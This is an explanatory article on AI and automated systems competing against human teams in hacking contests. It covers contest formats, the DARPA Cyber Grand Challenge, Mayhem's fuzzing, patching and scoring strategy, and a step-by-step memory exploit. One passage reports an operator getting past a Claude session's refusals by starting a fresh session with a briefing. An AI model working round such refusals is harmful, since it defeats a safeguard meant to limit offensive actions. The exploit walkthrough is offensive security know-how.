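# Autonomous systems against human teams in live hacking competitions

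## How live hacking competitions work and what it means for a machine to enter one

Capture-the-flag competitions are computer security contests in which teams break into computers set up by the organizers, or into one another's. They prove each break-in by handing over a *flag*, a secret string hidden in the target. The best-known contest takes place at DEF CON, a yearly security conference in Las Vegas. In August 2016 a program called Mayhem, which had just won a final for machines only, played there against fourteen human teams. It came last, according to the organizers' page, LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016).

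What it means for a machine to enter a live hacking competition depends on what the contest rewarded and what the people running the machine could do while it played, both of which vary a good deal. Since 2025, language-model agents (large language models connected to tools so they can act over many steps) have also entered human competitions. Their results range from first place to no challenges solved, and the contests they played were often different in kind.

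### Attack-defense competitions

In an attack-defense competition, every team runs the same flawed programs, which players call *services*. Each team repairs its own copies and attacks the other teams' copies. Each service has a normal function, such as storing messages, and the team must keep it working throughout the competition.

Each team receives a virtual machine with all the services on it. Teams normally have an hour alone with their machines before the organizers open the network between them, according to *Playing a CTF*, a primer from the organizers of ENOWARS, one such contest. A game server then connects to every team's machine at short intervals. It stores a new flag in each service, using the service as an ordinary customer would, and later retrieves the flag with a token that the other teams do not have. This is the *availability check*. If the flag comes back, the service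 still works. The game server never attacks anything. Rival teams want the same flag but lack the token, so they have to get in through a flaw in the service.

The game runs in *rounds*, fixed intervals after which the organizers test the services, run or count the attacks, and award points. New flags arrive every few minutes, so a single break-in earns few points. Human teams therefore automate much of the game, writing scripts that repeat an attack against every opponent and submit the stolen flags. A team protects its own flags by installing a *patch*, a changed version of the program meant to remove a flaw. It cannot just block its rivals' traffic, because the contest network disguises where each request comes from.

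LegitBS explains that organizers have to score availability because teams would otherwise switch off their services to keep them safe, leaving nothing to attack.

Organizers score these competitions differently. At DEF CON in 2018, under the rules in Order of the Overflow's *A New Order for a New Era*, stolen flags made up 40% of the score and resisting attacks another 40%. The remaining 20% came from separate problems on which all teams competed for the best solution. Uptime earned no points because the organizers ran the services themselves and refused to deploy any patch that broke one. In 2016, teams uploaded each attack as a *proof of vulnerability* instead of launching it themselves, and the scoring system ran it to check whether it exploited the flaw.

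### One invented service over four rounds

Suppose three teams, A, B and C, each run a copy of a service named Locker. A visitor stores a note under a name and a password, and gets it back by giving both. Locker has one bug. It compares only as many characters of the password as the visitor types, so an empty password opens every note. The organizers publish the name of the note that holds the current flag. Similarly, iCTF, a real university competition, gives players an identifier for each current flag. A team earns 10 points each round for passing the availability check, and every stolen flag moves 5 points from the victim to the thief.

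In round 1, nobody has found the flaw. The game server stores its flags and fetches them back with the right passwords, and each team gets 10 points.

In round 2, team B spots the faulty comparison, repairs its own copy and sends empty passwords to the other two. It collects two flags. Teams A and C still pass their checks, but each loses 5 points.

In round 3, team A notices the empty passwords in its recorded traffic and hurriedly installs a patch that refuses any password shorter than twelve characters. The patch blocks B's attack, but A also fails the availability check because the game server uses ten-character passwords, so A earns nothing. C, which has noticed nothing, passes its check but loses another flag.

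In round 4, team A deploys a better patch that compares the whole password. A's service passes the check and B's attack on it fails, but B continues to steal from C.

| Team | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 60 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

A detected an attack, worked out how it functioned and eventually produced a sound repair, yet it is level with C, which did nothing. A would pull ahead if play continued, but it would be behind if its second patch had taken one round longer. The standings don't show which of the two teams understood the program. Although the weights in this example are arbitrary, under any rule that scores availability a repair can lose a team more points than the attack it stops.

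### Puzzle competitions

In a puzzle competition, which players call "jeopardy-style", teams work on separate challenges published by the organizers and never access each other's machines. A challenge might be an encrypted message to read, a program to reverse-engineer, or a website with a security flaw. Each one hides a flag, and a team that submits the flag gets the points for that challenge. A team's final score is the sum of its points, and organizers typically break ties by when teams solved their challenges.

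A team's opponent is in effect the person who wrote the challenge, since the team has no service to keep running and no attacker to fend off. The other teams matter only in the standings. Because the challenges are independent, an entrant that can run many copies of itself can work on all of them at once.

The format is simple to run, so contests can be very large. PicoCTF, a contest aimed at high-school students, drew 10,460 teams in March 2025, of which 6,533 solved at least one challenge, according to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. DEF CON uses both formats. In 2016 an online puzzle contest served as a qualifier for its attack-defense final, so a result "at DEF CON" is hard to interpret without knowing which format it came from.

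### Collegiate defense competitions

The Center for Infrastructure Assurance and Security in San Antonio hosted the first Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in 2005 to test how well students could protect a company's network. According to Stanford Applied Cyber's *Cyber Defense*, each team of eight takes over a ready-made network, typically an even mix of Linux and Windows machines, and has to keep its websites, mail servers and other services available. The students defend the network as the *blue team*, and the organizers bring in security professionals to attack it as the *red team*.

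The blue teams do not attack each other. Under the 2026 national rules in NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), a team that takes offensive action against any system outside its own network faces immediate disqualification. Throughout the event, the organizers send each team *injects*, business tasks such as setting up a new service or documenting a security policy, each with a deadline.

Teams gain points for working services and completed injects. They lose points when the red team gets in, when they breach their promised service levels and when they ask the organizers to rescue a system. Regions set their own weights. NECCDL, the organizer in the Northeast, gives half the points for service checks and half for injects, and deducts up to 50% of the possible total for red-team success. Teams can recover some of those points with a good incident report explaining what the attackers did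 and how the team repaired the damage.

In this format, half of a score may depend on written work that people grade. Unlike a puzzle, the opposition is made up of people who can change their methods when a defense stops them. Mayhem's makers built it to find flaws in programs, a skill that would earn only part of the points here.

### On what terms a machine enters

Most of these contests have entry rules written for people, so a machine has to enter as some kind of guest. The collegiate rules admit only full-time students, at most eight to a team. They also forbid team-built tools that use cloud computing outside the contest network. Taken literally, this would exclude an agent whose model runs in a company's data center. Organizers have made exceptions. At the national final in April 2026, Anthropic fielded a blue team of up to 32 Claude agents against ten student teams, according to The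 Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). The national rules also exclude exhibition teams from the rankings, so a guest's "place" may only be the position its score would have earned.

Codegate, a South Korean competition, treated its AI entrant similarly in July 2026. 김 (2026), in *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*, reported that an "AI hacker" from the university KAIST and the contest's own forum played by invitation and received a place in both the general and junior divisions, with no effect on the prizes. In 2016, by contrast, the DEF CON organizers adopted the format of the machine-only contest because Mayhem was coming, and fourteen human teams had to learn it.

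The other thing to settle is how much the people behind the machine do during play. Four degrees are worth keeping apart:

- Nobody has any contact with the system once play begins. The machine-only final of August 2016 worked this way: no human operator could guide a system's actions, as Shapira (2026), in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, recounts.
- People restart or repair the system when it breaks, but give it no advice about the game.
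- People steer. They choose which target or challenge the system takes on, add information, or tell it to drop a line of attack.
- The entrant is a human team, and its members use AI tools as they see fit.

Entries that their makers or the press call autonomous fall at different points on this scale. At a Hack The Box puzzle contest in March 2025, an Anthropic researcher started a script and went back to moving into a new apartment while Claude solved challenges and submitted flags. At PicoCTF the same month, a researcher spent part of the contest typing challenges into an ordinary chat window and discussing them with Claude, and at other times Claude had a Linux machine with security tools. Anthropic reports one finishing place for the whole contest. The Star reported that the 2026 national blue team worked "with little help" from employees, which could mean two reboots or a dozen hints.

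Even repairing a system can be hard to distinguish from steering it. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026) describes attacking student networks with a group of Claude agents at the Western regional final in March 2026. When one AI session began to refuse every hostile action, Qweary ended it and opened a new one with the same prompt and a briefing on what was under way, so the restart also gave the system advice.

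Some human teams use AI too, so a machine's ranking in a 2026 competition may well compare it with people who had AI help. At that regional final, Anthropic sponsored the student teams with $100 each in Claude usage, which gave them some of the same help as the all-Claude entrant. In a 2026 Hack The Box event, 17 of the top 25 finishers used agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*.

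The amount of work people do before a competition varies just as widely. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, ran two puzzle competitions for agents and humans in 2025. One entrant, CAI, spent about 500 hours building its system, and another spent 17 hours improving the prompts for existing models, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. Both could let their systems run without human help once play began.

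### The main entries, by date

| Date | Competition | Format | Entrant | Place | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | DEF CON final | Attack-defense | Mayhem | 15th of 15 | LegitBS |
| February 2025 | Western collegiate qualifier | Collegiate defense | Claude | 10th of 28 | Anthropic |
| March 2025 | PicoCTF | Puzzle | Claude | 297th of 10,460 | Anthropic |
| March 2025 | AI vs. Humans, Hack The Box | Puzzle | CAI, the best-placed agent | 20th of 403 registered | Shapira |
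| March 2025 | Western collegiate regional final | Collegiate defense | Claude | 6th of 9 | Anthropic |
| 2025 | Cyber Apocalypse, Hack The Box | Puzzle | CAI, the best-placed agent | 859th, in a field with 8,129 human teams | Shapira |
| April 2025 | PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier | Puzzle | Claude | No challenge solved in either | Anthropic |
| June 2025 | Airbnb's invitational for technology companies | Puzzle | Claude | 39th of about 180 | Anthropic |
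| 2026 | BSidesSF | Puzzle | Veria Labs, with several models racing on each challenge | 1st of 688, level on points with 15 others | Shapira |
| March 2026 | Western collegiate regional final | Collegiate defense | 30 to 40 Claude agents | 5th of 9 | Qweary |
| April 2026 | National collegiate final | Collegiate defense | Up to 32 Claude agents | 7th of 11 | The Star |
| July 2026 | Codegate final | Puzzle | KAIST's "AI hacker" | 18th in the general division, 2nd in the junior | 김 |

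## How Mayhem worked and how the machine-only final was scored

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in a Las Vegas hotel on August 4, 2016, the day before DEF CON opened. Seven *cyber reasoning systems*, programs that find, exploit and patch flaws in other programs without human help, competed against one another in an attack-defense contest. The top three prizes were $2 million, $1 million and $750,000, according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). More than 100 teams had registered, and the finalists ranged from Raytheon, a large defense contractor, to two researchers from the University of Idaho.

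Play ran from 9:00 a.m. to 6:13 p.m. over 96 rounds, numbered 0 to 95, according to Lunge Technology's archive page, *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Each round lasted about four and a half minutes. To keep people out of the game, the referees disconnected every cable that crossed the wall around the machines and banned wireless devices inside it. Under DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge CFE Event Plan* (2016), data could only travel outward, on discs moved by a robot.

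Over the day DARPA released 82 programs, usually with 15 in play at a time. The systems received them only as compiled machine instructions, without the source code. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system DARPA had made for the contest. DECREE had no files and offered programs only seven functions (stop, send data, receive data, wait for data, claim memory, release memory and get random numbers), compared with hundreds in a normal operating system. In *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, Team Shellphish (2017), which built the third-placed system, credited this simplicity more than anything else with making the contest possible at the time. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which held its final in 2025, switched to real open-source software written in C and Java (*SoK*, 2026).

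### Finding a flaw

Mayhem began as a research project at Carnegie Mellon University. Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, in *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, described an early version that worked on raw compiled programs and supplied a working exploit with every bug it reported. Three of the researchers founded a company, ForAllSecure, which entered a much-extended Mayhem in the contest. One of them later described its design: Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*. Mayhem relied on two ways of finding bugs, fuzzing and symbolic execution, and a tiny program is enough to show why it needed both:

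```
read a 32-bit number n
if 3*n + 7 equals 6172:
    read a message
    copy the message into a space of 16 bytes
```

The flaw is in the last line. The program never checks how long the message is, so one that is too long overwrites neighboring memory. That memory may hold the address of the instruction the program will run next, so an attacker who changes it can take control of the program.

*Fuzzing* means running a program again and again on guessed inputs and watching for crashes. A good fuzzer changes a few bytes of an earlier input and, if the new version reaches code that no earlier input reached, keeps it as a starting point for more changes. ForAllSecure says fuzzing can run hundreds of tests a second, but only one of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values of *n* gets past the second line of the tiny program. At 500 random guesses a second, a fuzzer would need about 100 days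 on average to find that value, and the final lasted nine hours.

*Symbolic execution* treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra. The tool follows the program's instructions without giving *n* a value, and when it reaches the "if" it writes down the condition for each path the program could take. For the path that leads to the flaw, the condition is 3*n* + 7 = 6172. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying such conditions, returns *n* = 2055 almost at once. The method's weakness is the number of paths. Twenty independent "if" lines already create more than a million, and following a single path can take seconds or longer.

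Mayhem ran both fuzzing and symbolic execution and passed inputs between them. On the tiny program, symbolic execution would compute 2055 and give the fuzzer an input containing that number and a short message. The fuzzer would then keep altering the input until a longer message crashed the program. The bug would be counted as a fuzzing discovery.

Fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs in the contest and symbolic execution found 33%, but Brumley points out that these percentages only reflect which technique made the final discovery. Symbolic execution had often reached the promising code first. With fuzzing alone, Mayhem would probably have found well under two-thirds of the bugs, though nobody seems to have tested this. Fuzzing alone also wouldn't have distinguished Mayhem from its rivals, since all seven finalists used the same free fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop.

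DARPA's scoring system gave no points for a crash alone. It required a proof of vulnerability, which could take either of two forms. An attack could crash the program with values agreed in advance in two of the processor's registers, including the one that holds the address of the next instruction. Or it could read four consecutive bytes from a page of secret data, which served as the flag. To turn a crash into a proof, a system has to learn which bytes of the input end up where. Mechanical Phish, Team Shellphish's system, had a component that changed the crashing input one byte at a time and monitored the registers. When that was too crude, a slower component used symbolic execution. Mayhem's builders had it explore the code around each crash because they thought one bug often has others nearby.

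### Repairing a program without its source code

Mayhem repaired programs by rewriting their machine instructions, and it could do so before it knew of any bug. Brumley compares this general hardening to fitting seatbelts. One measure places a secret value next to a stored address that an overlong message would overwrite. The program checks the secret value before using the address and stops if the value has changed. The flaw remains but is much harder to exploit.

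Once Mayhem had found a bug, it could also rewrite the faulty code and insert a safety check. In the tiny program, the check would test that the message is at most 16 bytes long.

Either kind of rewrite can damage a program, so Mayhem generated regression tests as soon as it received a new program. These tests are sample inputs with a record of how the original program responded. Mayhem replayed them on every patched version to see whether the behavior had changed and how much the patch slowed the program or increased its memory use. It then compared these measurements across the candidate patches for each program and selected the best one.

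DARPA wanted systems to fix individual bugs, and it penalized patches that made a program slower or larger, partly to discourage blanket hardening. This did not quite work, according to *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), a paper by the scoring system's designers. The contest programs were so small that one extra page of memory could wipe out the availability score, so the organizers padded each program with an embedded PDF and a pointless calculation over it. Teams noticed during practice that they could delete both. The space and time they saved offset the overhead of general hardening, and many patched programs were leaner than the originals.

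### The scoring formula

For every program in every round, each system received

**score = availability × security × evaluation × 100**

and its final score was the sum over all programs and rounds.

*Availability* was a factor from 0 to 1, equal to the lower of two scores. The referees based the function score on how many ordinary requests a program answered correctly, and the performance score on how much time and memory it used. A patch could add up to 5% to running time or memory without penalty.

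*Security* was 2 if no opponent exploited the program in that round and 1 if any did, whether one or all six.

*Evaluation* rewarded attacks on a scale from 1 to 2. It was 1 plus the fraction of the six opponents whose copy of the program the system exploited, so exploiting two opponents' copies gave 1.33.

| One program in one round | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent exploits it, and the system exploits nobody | 1 × 1 × 1 × 100 | 100 |
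| Nobody exploits it, and the system exploits nobody | 1 × 2 × 1 × 100 | 200 |
| Nobody exploits it, and the system exploits two opponents | 1 × 2 × 1.33 × 100 | 267 |
| Nobody exploits it, and the system exploits all six | 1 × 2 × 2 × 100 | 400 |
| The system is replacing it with a new patch | 0 × security × evaluation × 100 | 0 |

The last row comes from DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016). If a system submitted a patch in round *n*, the referees took the program down for round *n* + 1. The program scored zero that round, and opponents could download the patched version and look for weaknesses. The patch went live in round *n* + 2.

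### When a patch paid for itself

Suppose an opponent exploits a program in every round, and the defending system submits a flawless patch in round 10. The program would earn 100 points a round without the patch, but with it earns nothing in round 11 and 200 points in each later round. The totals are equal at the end of round 12, and from round 13 the patched program gains an extra 100 points a round. The patch isn't worth submitting if DARPA is about to retire the program. It also isn't worth submitting if it halves availability, because the patched program would then earn the same 100 points a round as the exploited one and never make up the points lost in round 11.

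Patching a program that nobody is attacking loses 200 points immediately. The patch raises the total score only if it later prevents more than two rounds of exploitation, and the system has to decide before it is clear whether anyone will attack. If *p* is the chance that someone will exploit the program and *k* is the number of rounds of exploitation the patch would then prevent, patching early raises the expected score when *p* × *k* is greater than 2.

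The seven systems exploited only 20 of the 82 programs. With *p* at about a quarter, *k* had to be above eight rounds. Price and colleagues conclude that the best strategy was to patch only in response to a successful attack, and that several teams lost points by patching programs nobody exploited.

Early patching looks better in the raw numbers than that suggests. fuzyll (2016), a blogger who worked through DARPA's score files, published a round-by-round table. Counting each program once for every round it was in play gives 1,422 cases, and the table implies that at least one competitor had a working attack in 259 of them, or about 13 rounds for each of the 20 programs that were attacked. Flawless patches on all 82 programs, installed before the first attack, would have saved roughly 25,900 points and lost 16,400. The net gain of about 9,500 points is smaller than the gain from patching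 only the 20 that were attacked.

Real patches sometimes broke programs or slowed them down, which hurt Mechanical Phish's score. Its builders expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the programs, so they set it to patch nearly everything. It produced patches for 78 programs, then withdrew 10 that broke the program and 7 that slowed it too much. It lost about 17,000 points from the rounds of downtime alone. Team Shellphish recalculated the game and found that Mechanical Phish would have scored 12,613 more points if it had never patched. If it had patched each program just after attacking it, before rivals could copy the exploit, it would have scored 17,054 more points and won.

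A system that waited for an attack had no reliable way of telling that an opponent had broken in. The referees reported when a program crashed, but the cause might be an exploit or just a bad input. Mayhem's builders tried to predict attacks instead, their team captain, Alex Rebert, told Vamosi on *The Hacker Mind Podcast*. If Mayhem found a bug within seconds of starting on a program, other systems would probably find it too, which was a reason to patch. If a patch slowed a program by more than 5%, Mayhem held it back unless an attack seemed likely. Mayhem patched only 10 programs in the final.

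Mayhem also bluffed by sending its opponents inputs that crashed a program but that it could not exploit. A rival set to patch after any crash would then lose a round to unnecessary downtime. The rules did not penalize failed attacks. It is unclear whether the bluff worked on any rival.

### The scores and Mayhem's stall

| Place | System | Team | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 |
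| 2 | Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 |
| 3 | Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 |
| 4 | Rubeus | DeepRed | 251,759 |
| 5 | Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 |
| 6 | Jima | CSDS | 246,437 |
| 7 | Crspy | Disekt | 236,248 |

A perfect performance would have scored 568,800 points, so the winner earned less than half of the possible total. The last-place system finished only 12.5% behind the winner.

Mayhem built its winning lead in the first 38 rounds. In fuzyll's table it leads from round 7, and at the end of round 37 it was 8,829 points ahead of Xandra. From then on, it earned almost exactly as many points per round as a machine that neither attacked nor patched would have. At first this had little to do with Mayhem, since no machine's attacks worked in rounds 38 and 39. But Mayhem captured 185 of its 187 flags in the first 49 rounds and did little after that.

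According to the referees' notes in DARPA's *CFE Event Log* (2016), ForAllSecure told them in round 67 that Mayhem should be submitting attacks in every round, against every team, but that the published data showed it wasn't. The team wanted a full reboot if this had been going on for a few rounds. The referees found that Mayhem was still uploading attacks, but for programs that were no longer in play. Each upload had to include a program's identification number, and one number they checked in round 68 belonged to a program that had left the game in round 51. In round 70 they checked the last 300 rejected uploads and found that none were for a current program.

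DARPA paused the game for 20 minutes in round 71 in case its own equipment was at fault. The referees then sent the server a dummy attack with a valid program number and two deliberate mistakes in other fields. The server returned errors only for the mistakes, so its list of programs was up to date and the fault was in Mayhem. The event plan didn't provide for restarting a system in that situation, but DARPA's program manager offered to allow a reboot if every team agreed. By round 85 the teams had voted it down.

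The cause of the stall is less certain. fuzyll attributes it to Mayhem taking too long to receive data, which would fit with a system working through a backlog and responding to data that was 17 rounds old. Rebert said during the event that Mayhem had stopped submitting both patches and attacks, but the log shows that a referee was still receiving valid patched programs from it in round 86. Mayhem lost no rounds to downtime in that stretch, so these were presumably files it had submitted before, which the rules let a team resubmit without penalty. Mayhem also uploaded an attack in round 95, the last of the game.

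The stall barely affected the result. A program left unchanged earned 200 points in any round in which nobody exploited it. Few attacks were succeeding, so Xandra gained only 823 points on Mayhem in the last 58 rounds. By fuzyll's count, a machine that did nothing all day would have come third. Mechanical Phish captured 402 flags to Mayhem's 187 but finished 15,590 points behind it.

Some of that gap was bad luck. In round 39 Mechanical Phish patched one program, and the measured performance of all its other patched programs collapsed. It withdrew every patch and scored 1,048 in round 40, when most of its rivals scored between 2,700 and 2,900. Two other teams told Team Shellphish that the load from one program had similarly lowered the measurements of their others. Availability scores also differed between teams in a program's first round, when all seven were running identical copies and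 should have scored the same. Mechanical Phish had the lowest average, 1.6 percentage points below the highest. Team Shellphish estimate that swapping the luckiest and unluckiest teams' measurements could make up a 3.2% difference in total score. That is more than the gap between any two neighboring teams from second to sixth place, but not enough to have changed Mayhem's win.

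## The 2016 DEF CON final: rules, play and scores

Mayhem's win in the machine-only contest earned it a place in a human contest that began the next morning. At the awards ceremony on August 5, the DEF CON organizers formally invited Mayhem to that weekend's capture-the-flag final, and ForAllSecure accepted (DARPA, 2016). CTFtime, a site that collects competition results, lists a start time that corresponds to 11 a.m. in Las Vegas.

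The invitation was expected, because Legitimate Business Syndicate (LegitBS), which ran the final from 2013 to 2017, had announced a year earlier that the winning machine would play. It had also rebuilt its contest so that a machine could compete. Mayhem joined fourteen human teams. Six had qualified through other competitions, including the 2015 final, and LegitBS filled the other eight places through its online qualifier in May.

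### Uploads in place of direct attacks

In earlier finals, each team had an account on a server that ran its services, and could replace programs there and stop misbehaving processes. This sometimes let players protect their flags without understanding the flawed programs. They might run a service inside a virtual machine that shielded its memory, for example, or block the system calls that read files. Organizers called these "superman defenses", and LegitBS wrote that ruling them out took considerable effort.

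LegitBS adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge format for 2016, in which teams have no server and upload their patches and proofs of vulnerability to a scoring system. *Rise of the Machines* (宋, 2016), a set of slides by a player on the team b1o0p, compares this format with an ordinary attack-defense competition. The table below combines that comparison with the organizers' description.

| | Ordinary attack-defense competition | 2016 DEF CON final |
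|---|---|---|
| Platform | Various processors and operating systems | DECREE only |
| Installing a patch | Replace the program on the team's server | Upload it to the scoring system |
| Attacking | Send the attack to a rival's server | Upload a proof of vulnerability, which the scoring system runs |
| Flag | A file that the organizers change every round | Random data in the program's memory (or, as an alternative proof, control of two registers) |
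| Traffic records | A recording from the organizers | A live feed that the team has to capture and decode |
| Firewall | A wrapper around the program | Uploaded filtering rules |
| Rivals' patches | Often secret | Public |

The traffic feed gave each team a copy of the traffic its own programs received, both the organizers' test requests and rivals' attacks. The victim could study an attack in the feed as a working example and use it against other teams. Rebert, Mayhem's team captain, told Vamosi that teams get many of their exploits this way.

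The firewall let a team block suspicious messages before they reached a program. Writing a firewall rule took less work than rewriting the program, but 宋 points out that a badly chosen rule could block the organizers' test requests and lose the team points for availability.

The biggest change for human players was that every patch and every set of firewall rules became public when a team put it into use. LegitBS defended this as realistic, since attackers routinely study real software updates to learn which flaws they fix, so there was little reason to let teams hide theirs. A team could follow how a strong rival's repairs developed over the game, or install the rival's program as its own.

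### An attack and a patch from round 16 to round 22

LegitBS explained the new rules with an invented example in which three teams, ShadyTel, Milliways and Psychoholics, all run the same program.

In round 16, ShadyTel has an exploit that works against Milliways. It writes the exploit in C as a proof of vulnerability and uploads it, naming the program and the target. The exploit is unreliable, so ShadyTel asks the scoring system to run it ten times per round. If each attempt had a 20% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in ten would be about 89%.

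From round 17, the scoring system runs the attack against Milliways' copy, mixed in with ordinary test requests. When the attack succeeds, ShadyTel gains points and Milliways loses them. But every attempt appears in Milliways' traffic feed, and ten a round are easy to notice.

Milliways finds the attack there, confirms that its program is vulnerable and uploads a patched version in round 20.

In round 21, Milliways' program fails every availability test because patching makes a program unavailable for one round, as it did in DARPA's contest. Attacks on the program also fail that round. Meanwhile, the patched version becomes public, and both ShadyTel and Psychoholics download it.

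In round 22, the patched program goes live and passes its tests. By then, Milliways has spent four rounds under attack and one without service. ShadyTel has had one round to look for a way around the patch before it took effect.

Meanwhile, Psychoholics have been writing their own patch, which already fixes the same flaw, but they notice that Milliways' patch is smaller and faster and uses less memory. Efficiency counts towards the score, as it did in DARPA's formula, so they drop their own patch and use Milliways'.

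### What the format gave the machine and what it gave people

LegitBS provided the same programming interfaces as DARPA, so Mayhem could in principle download programs, read traffic, and upload patches and attacks just as it had on August 4. The final also used the same platform, DECREE. Mayhem was built so tightly around DECREE that it could not have competed in an ordinary DEF CON final, where the platform is announced at the last moment.

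Human players had to learn the format the machine was built for, but they had plenty of time. Eyre, a player on the Carnegie Mellon team PPP, told Vamosi that players were used to hearing the rules about 24 hours before a final. This time they had known the platform for a year. A third of the challenges in the May qualifier used DECREE, and several required a proof of vulnerability, according to Trail of Bits' *2000 cuts with Binary Ninja* (2016). In June LegitBS published the format and pointed teams to a simulator that let them practice uploading but did not run what they uploaded.

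PPP wrote tools to automate its analysis and built a small fuzzer, less extensive than Mayhem's. At b1o0p, one player compared patched programs with the originals, another wrote tools for altering programs and replaying recorded traffic, and a third set up a monitor that reported changes on the organizers' platform to the team's chat.

Several PPP members had also worked on Mayhem, and the team's faculty mentor, Brumley, ran ForAllSecure. PPP's captain, Tyler, had spent two years working with the Cyber Grand Challenge platform. The other human teams could not have prepared nearly as much in a year.

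Players disagreed about whether it was good for the contest to fix the platform a year ahead. In the August 2015 post *CTF is Dead, Long Live CTF*, Fuzyll argued that earlier finals had rewarded individual skill because nobody could be sure which platform to build tools for. Teams usually guessed right, but a wrong guess meant a lot of extra work. When the organizers switched to a newer internet addressing system in 2011, Fuzyll's team had to rewrite all its defenses on the first day. Fuzyll predicted that with so much notice, every serious team would have to build its own cyber reasoning system or borrow parts of one, and that the final might measure little except the quality of the tools. After talking to participants in August 2016, Fuzyll felt this had largely happened. Ned, who had worked on Mayhem and also played for PPP, liked the format because it removed much of the usual randomness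 and presented the problems cleanly.

LegitBS used its own processor design in 2017, which made existing tools much less useful. Fuzyll took this as a sign that the organizers shared the concern. They may have, but the plan was older than the 2016 final. According to Legitimate Business Syndicate's *Building DEF CON CTF* (2017), the designer had told the group in January 2014 that its last contest should have a fully custom architecture.

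The choice of programs favored people more clearly. 宋 counts eight programs in the DEF CON final and 82 in the machine-only contest. Tyler recalled that DARPA's programs had ranged from easy to slightly hard, while those at DEF CON were all very hard. On August 4 the systems had received a new program every seven minutes on average, too fast for any human team to examine them all. With eight programs spread over three days, people could study each one closely, and Mayhem gained much less from its ability to work on many at once.

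### Expectations before the match

DARPA expected Mayhem to lose. Mike Walker, who managed the Cyber Grand Challenge, said in July that the winning system would probably not do very well against people, according to MIT Technology Review's *DARPA Hopes Automation Can Create the Perfect Hacker*. He thought such software could be useful long before it matched elite hackers, because anything that helped the military find its own flaws faster was worth having. On August 5 he said, "Any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking." He added that the first few minutes would be worth watching, because automation could have an advantage then.

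Speed was also the only way for a machine to win that Fuzyll had considered a year earlier. Unlike a chess computer, which has to wait for its opponent's move, a team in an attack-defense competition can find, exploit and patch flaws as fast as it is able, so a fast enough system could in theory finish all the programs almost as soon as play began. Fuzyll thought this unlikely in 2016, since LegitBS would write very difficult programs and no existing system seemed that far ahead.

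The opposition was also very strong. DEFKOR, the South Korean team that had won in 2015, included Jung Hoon Lee (Lokihardt). Lee had broken into three major web browsers at a single Pwn2Own, a contest in which hackers attack real products, and Brumley considers him the best hacker in the world.

### The course of play

The match ran from Friday to Sunday, August 5 to 7. Mayhem spent much of it near the bottom of the standings, second or third from last as Rebert remembered it. Brumley wrote that it was beating some of the teams on two of the three days. LegitBS, which had less reason to exaggerate Mayhem's performance, said that it pulled ahead of human teams many times. Eyre remembered that PPP was surprised when Mayhem began scoring against human opponents.

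These accounts don't identify the teams Mayhem led or give the margins. ForAllSecure's side also appears to have spread a more impressive claim, that Mayhem had solved seven of the eight programs. 宋, at least, had heard this claim and didn't believe it. The programs often contained several flaws, so a working attack on one flaw did not mean Mayhem had solved the program.

Tyler said the organizers loosened the rules of the machine-only contest and let people work on Mayhem. Most of this work seems to have been maintenance. Some of the ForAllSecure team sat with Mayhem to make sure it ran smoothly, and Rebert spent much of one night fixing the way it read its traffic feed, in which LegitBS's system had swapped sender and receiver. Nobody describes a person choosing Mayhem's targets or writing its attacks, so it belongs with the systems that people repair but do not direct.

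The public patches made it hard for the human teams to keep track of their targets. Fifteen teams with eight programs each meant up to 120 copies in play, and any of them could change from one round to the next. An exploit that worked against one team's version might fail against another's, so players had to track every patch to know which attack to send to which team. Eyre thought automated analysis could help. At least one human team had a good deal of it. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) describes how Shellphish used its own system, also called Mechanical Phish, to assist its players.

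### An exploit made from a single zero byte

Mayhem's best attack was on a program labeled LEGIT_00004, which kept a small file system in memory. The program's author had planted a subtle flaw that leaked memory and did not expect Mayhem to find it. Mayhem instead found a flaw the author had introduced by accident. *Case Study* (2016), a ForAllSecure post republished by Security Boulevard, describes the attack.

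The accidental flaw was in the command for copying a file. The program reserved 20 bytes for the file's name and stored at most the first 20 characters. But it kept counting characters, up to about a thousand, and then wrote a zero byte at the position the count had reached, to mark the end of the name. An attacker who typed a longer name could therefore write a zero byte well outside the reserved space. The attacker could choose the byte's position but not its value, and could write only one at a time.

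Mayhem used the zero to overwrite the last byte of a stored *base pointer*, the address from which a program counts a fixed distance to find each of its variables. The copy command saved the main program's base pointer when it started and restored it when it finished. The zero lowered the saved address by 244 bytes, so when the copy command ended, the main program looked for all its variables 244 bytes below their actual locations.

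One of those variables was the space into which the program read the user's next command. The shift moved that space to the other side of a *return address*, the stored location to which the program jumps after it finishes reading. Addresses here are in hexadecimal, with only the last four digits shown:

| | Normally | After the zero byte |
|---|---|---|
| Base pointer | aff4 | af00 |
| Start of the space for the next command | a4a4 | a3b0 |
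| Return address | a408 | a408 |

A program fills such a space from lower addresses to higher ones. Normally the space began 156 bytes above the return address, so even a very long command extended away from it. After the change, the space began 88 bytes below the return address. Mayhem could then take control of the program by sending a command with 88 bytes of filler followed by an address of its choice, and the program would jump to that address as soon as it had read the line.

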